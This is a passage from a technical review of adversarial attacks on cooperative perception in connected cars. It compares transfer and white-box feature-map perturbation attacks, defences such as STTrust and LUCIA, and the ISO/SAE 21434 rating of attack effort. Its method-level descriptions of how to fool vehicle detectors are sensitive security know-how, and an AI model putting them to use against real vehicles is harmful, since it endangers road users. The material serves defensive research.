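| SECOND + V2VNet | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SECOND + AttFusion | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| SECOND + F-Cooper | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

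With five surrogates, the loss was between 0.18 and 0.38. Averaged over the six models, it was about 55% of the loss from the white-box attack. FLD accepted the attacker's data in more than 99% of cases.

This version took about five seconds per frame, and the white-box original was no faster. Both were far too slow for moving cars. Lin and colleagues therefore used the slow attack to prepare a faster one. A small network learns to predict suitable locations, and the attacker fills them with stored patterns from earlier perturbations. This takes 40 to 56 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, less than one LiDAR cycle, so an attacker without the victim's model could act in time.

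The fast version's results varied much more between models. It matched the slow version on SECOND with F-Cooper, but on SECOND with AttFusion it reduced AP@0.3 by only 0.07. The victim would have lost 0.04 of that just by ignoring the attacker.

The group also used V2V4Real, a dataset recorded with two real vehicles, where AP@0.3 was 0.57 without an attack. FLD lowered it to 0.48 with five surrogates, 0.45 with the fast version and 0.41 with the white-box original, so the effect isn't limited to simulated sensor data. But the victim also scored 0.57 without any data from the other car, so cooperation didn't improve its score on this measure even when there was no attack.

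### How unknown was the victim?

Every victim shared its backbone with two of the five surrogates and its fusion method with one. Lin and colleagues also tested smaller groups of surrogates, again with FLD in place. Three surrogates with mixed backbones reduced AP@0.3 by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.26 for all five. When none of the three had the victim's backbone, the reduction was 0.11. The attack therefore still has some effect when no surrogate shares the victim's backbone, but much of its strength comes from surrogates that resemble the victim.

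The group claims transfer only between models with compatible feature interfaces. At minimum, the feature maps need the same dimensions so that the attacker can add one perturbation to all of them. The victim must also be able to use the rest of the attacker's map, since the perturbation is a small change to an otherwise usable message. An interpreter in the victim's car, which some heterogeneous designs include, might therefore weaken the attack.

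This makes the attack most plausible for an insider whose car runs a compatible encoder that she cannot read. Her car produces a valid feature map, and the surrogates supply gradients in place of the ones she can't compute. The attack would be much harder for someone without a compatible encoder.

The attacker also needs to know the traffic situation. The fast version normally uses the feature maps of the victim and the other cars. When the attacker had only her own observations and the cars' relative positions, the attack reduced AP@0.3 by 0.09 instead of 0.30, and FLD accepted her data in only 37% of cases instead of 98%. In this test, losing the other cars' data weakened the attack more than losing the victim's model had.

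### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | What the attacker has | Similarity of the models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, plain transfer | One surrogate | Same architecture and training data, trained separately | AP@0.7 falls from 82.19 to 81.31 |
| Tu and colleagues, domain adaptation | One surrogate and intercepted feature maps | The same | AP@0.7 falls from 82.19 to 72.45 |
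| Wang, Muller and colleagues | One surrogate and the victim's previous feature map | Different fusion methods; backbones not stated | Victim detects nothing in 52% to 53% of frames with Where2comm as the surrogate, over 99% with the others |
| Lin and colleagues | Five surrogates and the other cars' feature maps | Two surrogates share the victim's backbone; compatible interfaces required | AP@0.3 falls by 0.18 to 0.38 |

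The results are not directly comparable. A fall in AP measures lost accuracy over a whole dataset, and AP@0.7 also penalises boxes that are slightly out of place, whereas the SOMBRA figures count only frames without a single detection. The attackers also had different amounts of time. In the vehicle test by Tu and colleagues, the attacker adjusted the perturbation once per frame, while SOMBRA used ten steps and the attack with five surrogates used 30.

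These differences can hardly explain why results range from almost no effect to almost complete success. Whether the models' feature maps encode information in the same way is probably more important. Tu and colleagues trained their two models separately and found that the maps didn't match. When they made the maps more alike, the attack improved, even though the architecture stayed the same. Lin and colleagues required compatible interfaces from the start, and the four models in the SOMBRA test may have had similar maps too.

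If this is right, a shared architecture is a weak predictor of whether an attack will transfer. An attacker's surrogate can work poorly even if it has the same design as the victim's model, and it can work well with a different fusion method if both models receive similar feature maps. Manufacturers who align their feature maps so that their cars can cooperate would then also make transfer attacks easier.

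None of the three studies tests this explanation directly. Researchers could test it by training several back ends on one shared encoder, training the same back ends again with separate encoders, and running the same attack on both groups. If the explanation is correct, the attack should transfer well within the first group and poorly within the second.

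## Why do researchers assume an attacker who knows the whole model?

An insider who can't obtain the victim's model can fall back on transfer attacks, but most papers on shared feature maps assume that she has the model. Wang, Muller and colleagues give the most reasons for this assumption in their paper on SOMBRA.

Researchers assume an attacker knows the whole model partly because an attacker might get it through shared standards, reverse engineering or the supply chain. All three routes are plausible, but no published case yet shows anyone using them to obtain the readable weights of a production car's perception model.

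Their other reason is that assuming a white-box attacker is standard practice for assessing the worst case, much as an engineer can test a bridge with a load heavier than any lorry that uses it. This argument doesn't depend on the three routes.

Researchers who claim that a defence is safe can rely on the worst-case argument alone, but those who claim that an attack threatens real cars must also explain how the attacker gets the model or show that she doesn't need it. Wang, Muller and colleagues need both arguments because they propose LUCIA as a defence and describe SOMBRA as a practical attack.

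However, they assume that the attacker, who knows all the weights, receives messages only from the victim. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gives the attacker full knowledge of the model but no access to the feature maps of honest cars other than the victim. This restriction makes an attack more convincing, since it works with less information, but it makes the test of a defence easier, because an attacker who also receives the other cars' messages might do better.

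### From military ciphers to NIST

The worst-case argument is much older than machine learning. In 1883 the linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system must remain safe even if the enemy obtains it. Only the key should be secret, because its users can replace it quickly. This requirement is a precaution and doesn't assume that the enemy always has the system.

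A perception model is more like a cipher's design than its key. The weights can be kept secret, like a key, but they would make a poor one because all cars in a homogeneous system share them and a carmaker can't replace them quickly. Partial knowledge of the model also helps an attacker, since perturbations made with a similar surrogate model can work on the victim's model, whereas a key that is almost right is useless against a good cipher.

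The comparison with cryptography is limited because no perception network comes with a guarantee comparable to that of a cipher that stays secure when everything except the key is public. Keeping the weights secret can therefore still be a sensible extra obstacle for attackers, as long as the carmaker doesn't rely on it.

Wang, Muller and colleagues cite the 2023 edition of a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also divides attackers into white-box, grey-box and black-box, in decreasing order of knowledge. NIST's white-box attacker knows both the model and its training data. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption and says the main reason for it is to test systems and defences against the worst case. It considers black-box attacks the most practical kind. The taxonomy therefore supports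 white-box testing but does not support the idea that real attackers usually have the model.

### Why extra knowledge cannot weaken the best attack

Suppose two attackers control the same car, receive the same messages, have the same time to compute and may send the same perturbations. The only difference is that one knows the victim's model.

An attack plan is a rule for choosing a perturbation from the available information. The uninformed attacker's plan has the form $s(x)$, where $x$ is what she receives. The informed attacker's plan has the form $t(x, \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the model. For every plan $s$, the informed attacker can use

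$$t(x, \theta) = s(x),$$

which means that she ignores the model and does exactly what the other attacker would do. Every plan open to the uninformed attacker is therefore also open to her. If $J$ is the success rate of a plan, it follows that

$$\max_t J(t) \ \geq\ \max_s J(s).$$

In the toy back end with weights 3, −2, 1 and −4, an attacker who raises or lowers each of the four inputs by 0.1 has 16 combinations to choose from. If she knows the weights, she picks the combination that lowers the score by 1.0. If she picks at random, she changes the score by zero on average. She might happen to pick the best combination, but she can't lower the score by more than the informed attacker can.

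Assuming a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model, is useful to a defender. If a carmaker could prove that no white-box attack on its system succeeds more than 10% of the time, the same limit would hold for every attacker with the same powers and less knowledge, and it would still hold if the model leaked. A test against an uninformed attacker sets no limit on what an informed one can do.

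The proof assumes that the victim's system stays the same. If the carmaker found out about a leak and changed its defence, the attacker's knowledge could mislead her. In an ordinary test the defence is fixed, so this doesn't happen.

### What a white-box test leaves open

The inequality compares the best possible plans. A researcher tests particular algorithms, and an algorithm can make poor use of what it knows.

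In SOMBRA's tests on Where2comm, the white-box attack succeeded in 55.24% of frames, while attacks computed on the other three models succeeded in up to 99.95%. These results are consistent with the inequality because the informed attacker could also have computed her perturbation on one of those models and sent it, so her best success rate is at least 99.95%.

Lin and colleagues got a similar result on V2V4Real. Their white-box attack, Pretend Benign, reduced AP@0.7 from 0.30 to 0.16. The fast version, which doesn't use the victim's model, reduced it to 0.11.

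Researchers should therefore try several attacks and report the strongest result, whatever knowledge it required. But even the strongest attack found so far gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. The carmaker in the example above needs an upper bound, which is very hard to prove for a large network. A white-box result is therefore not necessarily the worst case, although papers often treat it as one.

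The inequality also applies only to attackers with equal powers. It doesn't imply that one informed attacker is more dangerous than several uninformed ones. Suppose two honest cars send identical feature maps, three compromised cars send identical false ones, and the distance between a true map and a false one is 10. Each honest car differs from three others, for a total distance of 30, while each compromised car differs from two, for a total of 20. A defence such as LUCIA, which gives less trust to cars with larger totals, would then trust the compromised cars more than the honest ones.

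He et al. tested this kind of threat with Pretend Benign on Where2comm. With four attackers, their defence, GLST, kept AP@0.3 at 0.69, while defences that rely on a single measure of agreement did much worse. GLST combines three measures, including whether a sender's map matches the structure of the scene as the victim perceives it. The four attackers computed their perturbations independently, so the test didn't cover the worst case. Attackers who coordinated theirs might have done more damage.

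A test also has to specify how much computing time the attacker has. SOMBRA improves its perturbation in ten steps, so a defence that withstands it might still fail against an attacker who takes a hundred. The white-box form of Pretend Benign instead gives the attacker far more time than she would have on the road. That is acceptable for finding a defence's limits, but researchers can learn little from the results about what could happen in traffic.

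### When a defence only hides the gradient

A white-box attack can also fail because the defence gives the attacker useless gradients. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network still makes the same mistakes, but the attacker's usual search can't find them.

Rounding can have this effect, as with the 8-bit integers in the Tesla network. Suppose the victim misses a pedestrian if a certain number rounds to 3 instead of 2, and the attacker has raised it to 2.4. After a small change it still rounds to 2, so her search stops. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when she calculates the gradient. She then learns that higher values help and raises the number to 2.6, which the real system rounds to 3.

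*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-recognition defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, mainly by replacing the parts that blocked the gradient with smooth approximations.

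They also listed warning signs. One is that black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks, as happened with Where2comm. This makes it more likely that Where2comm masks its gradients, but doesn't prove it.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the whole attack around the defence, which goes further than finding a usable gradient. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 of the published defences they studied, although the developers had already tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. They explained that each defence needed an attack designed for its own weak point, rather than a particular tool the developers lacked, and that developers often stopped too early.

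Cooperative perception has the same problem. The adaptive test of LUCIA covered only one strategy, a slightly altered copy of the victim's feature map. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported much worse results for LUCIA against the older attack by Zhang and colleagues, which adds a false car. The paper's own defence, SABER, detected up to 67 percentage points more of these attacks than LUCIA and up to 96 points more than ROBOSAC. Since no detection rate can exceed 100%, LUCIA detected at most about 33% of the attacks and ROBOSAC at most about 4% in the settings with the largest gaps.

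The comparison has its own weaknesses. The group wants SABER to do well, and LUCIA gives cars less weight rather than declaring them malicious, so its detection rate depends on how low a weight the tester counts as a detection. But LUCIA's first author also worked on the newer paper, which makes an unfair test less likely. The attack wasn't new, so a defence can pass an adaptive test and still fail against an existing method that its developers didn't include.

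### What the mutual-view attack revealed

Under CAD, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, cars exchange occupancy maps. Tao and colleagues designed an attack that uses these maps to find places where a contradiction is unlikely.

The attack first measures how closely the maps of each pair of cars agree, using a quantity called mutual information:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

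Here $a$ and $b$ are what two cars report for a place (free, occupied or unknown), $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are how often each report occurs, and $p(a,b)$ is how often the two occur together. If one car's map doesn't help predict the other's, $p(a,b)$ equals $p(a)p(b)$, so the logarithm and $I$ are both zero. $I$ rises as the maps agree more predictably.

A neural network takes these values and the maps from five frames and predicts where a false object would be hardest to disprove two frames later. The attacker then uses the perception model's gradients to compute a perturbation for that place.

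The tests used the same simulated cases as Zhang and colleagues did, whose attack is the earlier one in the next table. The table shows how often each defence succeeded, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Like ROBOSAC, CP-Guard and GCP compare the detections made with other cars' data against the victim's own detections.

| Defence | Adding, earlier attack | Adding, mutual-view attack | Hiding, earlier attack | Hiding, mutual-view attack |
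|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 12.0% | 14.8% | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| CP-Guard | 18.1% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
| GCP | 12.2% | 13.0% | 15.0% | 14.2% |
| CAD | 83.5% | 32.0% | 90.1% | 78.2% |

According to the abstract, the attack reduces defence success rates by up to 62%. This is the relative change for CAD when the attacker adds an object:

$$\frac{83.5 - 32.0}{83.5} \approx 0.62$$

The drop is 51.5 percentage points. When the attacker hid an object, CAD's success rate fell by only 13%, because she has to attack wherever the real object is. The new attack had little room to improve on the earlier one against the other three defences, since the earlier attack already defeated them most of the time. In two cases the new attack did slightly worse.

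Both attacks in the comparison had white-box access, so the 62% doesn't measure the value of knowing the model. The mutual-view attacker did better because she could tell from CAD's own maps what the other cars could and couldn't see.

The attacker can stop early if the predicted risk of detection gets too high. In a test without this rule, CAD detected 85.3% of attacks that added an object. Longer attacks were also easier to detect. When Tao and colleagues extended the attack by three frames, CAD's detection rate rose from 32.0% to 63.2%, still below its 100% rate against the earlier attack under the same conditions.

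This limits the danger, because a brief false detection may not change how a car drives. The SABER paper by Liu and colleagues cites an analysis of a tracker that runs at 30 frames per second and forgets a known object only after 60 missed detections in a row, so an attacker would have to hide the object for two seconds. But a car may react much sooner to a new obstacle, so a short attack could still make it stop.

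### STTrust: checking a sender over time

The mutual-view attack and Pretend Benign both target places that the victim can't check well in a single frame. Lin and colleagues therefore propose STTrust, a defence that also compares each sender's data with that sender's earlier reports. This can reveal a false parked car, which may appear suddenly, jump or vanish instead of staying where it is.

The victim first compares the sender's feature map with its own and rejects the message if they disagree too much. It then shifts the sender's previous detections to allow for motion and measures how much they overlap with the current ones. An overlap of at least 0.45 counts in the sender's favor, 0.30 or less counts strongly against it, and anything in between counts mildly against it.

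Finally, the victim keeps a trust score for each sender. A new sender starts at 0 and needs five good results in a row to reach 1. After that, mild evidence against a sender lowers its score by 0.1 and strong evidence lowers it by 0.5. The victim uses a message only if the sender's score is at least 0.8 and the message passes the current checks. It permanently excludes a sender that fails almost all of its last 11 checks.

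The next table gives AP@0.3 for a victim that combines PointPillars with V2VNet. The last column is the score with a perfect defence that always ignores the attacker.

| Dataset | White-box attack, no defence | White-box attack, STTrust | Fast black-box attack, no defence | Fast black-box attack, STTrust | Attacker ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| V2XSet | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
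| V2V4Real | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

V2XSet is a simulated dataset with more realistic noise. The results on OPV2V are excellent, and STTrust adds only about 20 milliseconds per frame. GLST raised AP@0.3 only from 0.54 to 0.60 under the white-box attack on OPV2V. STTrust did less well with the fusion method F-Cooper, recovering about 62% of the accuracy lost to the fast attack.

The perfect score on V2V4Real says less than it seems to, because a defence that trusted nobody would also reach 0.57 there.

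STTrust also has to recognise a sender from one frame to the next. European cars change their pseudonyms, and after each change an honest car would presumably have to earn the victim's trust again. A car that the victim had excluded could return under a new pseudonym. Even if pseudonyms never changed, the victim would ignore a newcomer for at least five frames. At ten frames per second, a victim driving at 15 metres per second would travel 7.5 metres before it could use the newcomer's warning about a hidden pedestrian.

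None of the attacks in the table is designed to look consistent over time. An attacker who knew about STTrust would add that goal, and the mutual-view attack already keeps its false objects steady over several frames. The figures are therefore good evidence of how STTrust performs against Pretend Benign in its current form, but they don't show how much an informed attacker could achieve.

### The pseudo-random Bayesian defence

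STTrust treats the victim's own data as a reliable reference. Yu and colleagues drop this assumption and let the attacker corrupt the victim's own feature map as well. Their defence compares each frame with the last one it classified as sound.

The measure is Jaccard similarity. If two frames contain $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ detections and $|M|$ of them match, the similarity is

$$\frac{|M|}{|D_1| + |D_2| - |M|}.$$

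In the group's tests, consecutive frames had a similarity of about 0.8 without an attack and rarely more than 0.3 with one.

When the similarity drops too far, the victim divides the cars into two groups, combines the data within each group and compares both results with the reference. Cars in a group that passes get a point in their favour. Over many frames, these points reveal how many attackers there are. If the division is random, each attacker has a one-in-two chance of being in a given group, so the chance that the group contains none of $k$ attackers is about

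$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

If a quarter of the checks pass, $k$ is probably 2. The defence then estimates which two cars are the attackers using Bayesian inference, which updates a probability as evidence arrives. It also groups the most suspicious cars together, so the division is only partly random, which gives the method its name.

The defence needs an average of 2.5 checks per frame, however many cars take part. Yu and colleagues report that it restores detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its pre-attack level. Identifying the attackers takes time, though. In a test with five cars and purely random groups, the share of passed checks took 21 to 40 frames to settle, or two to four seconds at ten frames per second.

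Yu and colleagues call the setting "fully untrusted", but their method assumes that all cars run the same model, the first frame is correct, at least one car is honest, and the attacker chooses her cars in advance. It also assumes that all of the attacker's cars send false data in every frame under attack. An attacker who knew this could have her cars take turns sending false data, so that the points no longer separated them clearly from the honest ones.

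The similarity measure has a more basic weakness. Suppose the last good frame contained 20 cars and the attacker hides one of them. The other 19 still match, so the similarity is

$$\frac{19}{20 + 19 - 19} = 0.95,$$

which is higher than the usual value without an attack. Adding one false car gives almost the same result. The defence can detect an attack that disrupts the whole scene, as the group's attacker tries to do, but it would probably miss the removal of a single car in front of the victim. A careful insider would be more likely to attempt the latter.

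### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tricks, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the defences that researchers propose. In one of their cases, phishing websites got past an image-based detector with changes such as a blurred or cropped company logo. They call for threat models that account for what an attack costs.

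The objection applies to cooperative perception too. If a car accepts shared lists of objects, an attacker can stop it by adding a false box to a list and doesn't need SOMBRA. Research on subtle changes to feature maps could distract from simpler attacks on systems that are closer to deployment.

But phishing may be a poor guide to how criminals would attack a fleet that shares feature maps. No such fleet is known to exist, so nobody has been able to observe an attack on one. A real attacker may also not have to compute gradients herself. The fast attack by Lin and colleagues uses patterns that can be prepared in advance, so one skilled person could supply them to many unskilled attackers.

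A worst-case test shows what could happen if an attacker had the model. An estimate of risk also has to consider how hard it is to get the model, how many people might try and how much harm they could do. A 99% success rate in a white-box test therefore doesn't mean that such attacks are likely. It would also be wrong to conclude that a defence works because no attacks are known.

### Rating the effort

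Carmakers already have a method for estimating how hard an attack would be. ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, suggests rating five factors and adding up the points. More points mean more effort for the attacker. These are the example values in the standard's annex on attack feasibility:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
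| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

The attack's feasibility is high if the total is 13 points or fewer, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more.

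Suppose an attacker wants a copy of the victim's model that she can use to compute gradients. In the first case, the carmaker uses a public model unchanged. In the second, the car stores its own model in protected hardware, and the attacker has bought a second-hand computer of the same type. The scores below are illustrative and don't come from an assessment of a real car.

| Factor | Public model | Protected model |
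|---|---|---|
| Time needed | A week: 1 | Six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 4 | 36 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low |

The second total is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. If the experts needed one month instead of six, the total would fall to 23 and the feasibility rating would rise to low. If someone then published the weights, the first column would apply to every later attacker. A white-box test in effect starts after the weights are published and leaves out the effort of obtaining the model.

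The attacker also needs to control a car that takes part in the exchange. If this takes an expert a month, with restricted knowledge and specialised equipment, it scores 4 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 4 = 17 points. Counting each factor at its harder level, the complete attack scores 36 with the protected model and 17 with the public one, so even with a public model its feasibility is medium rather than high.

The standard allows a carmaker to rate a threat by the easiest attack that leads to it. In a system that shares lists of objects, an attacker can add a false car without using any model, so the threat would stay at 17 points however well the carmaker protected the weights.
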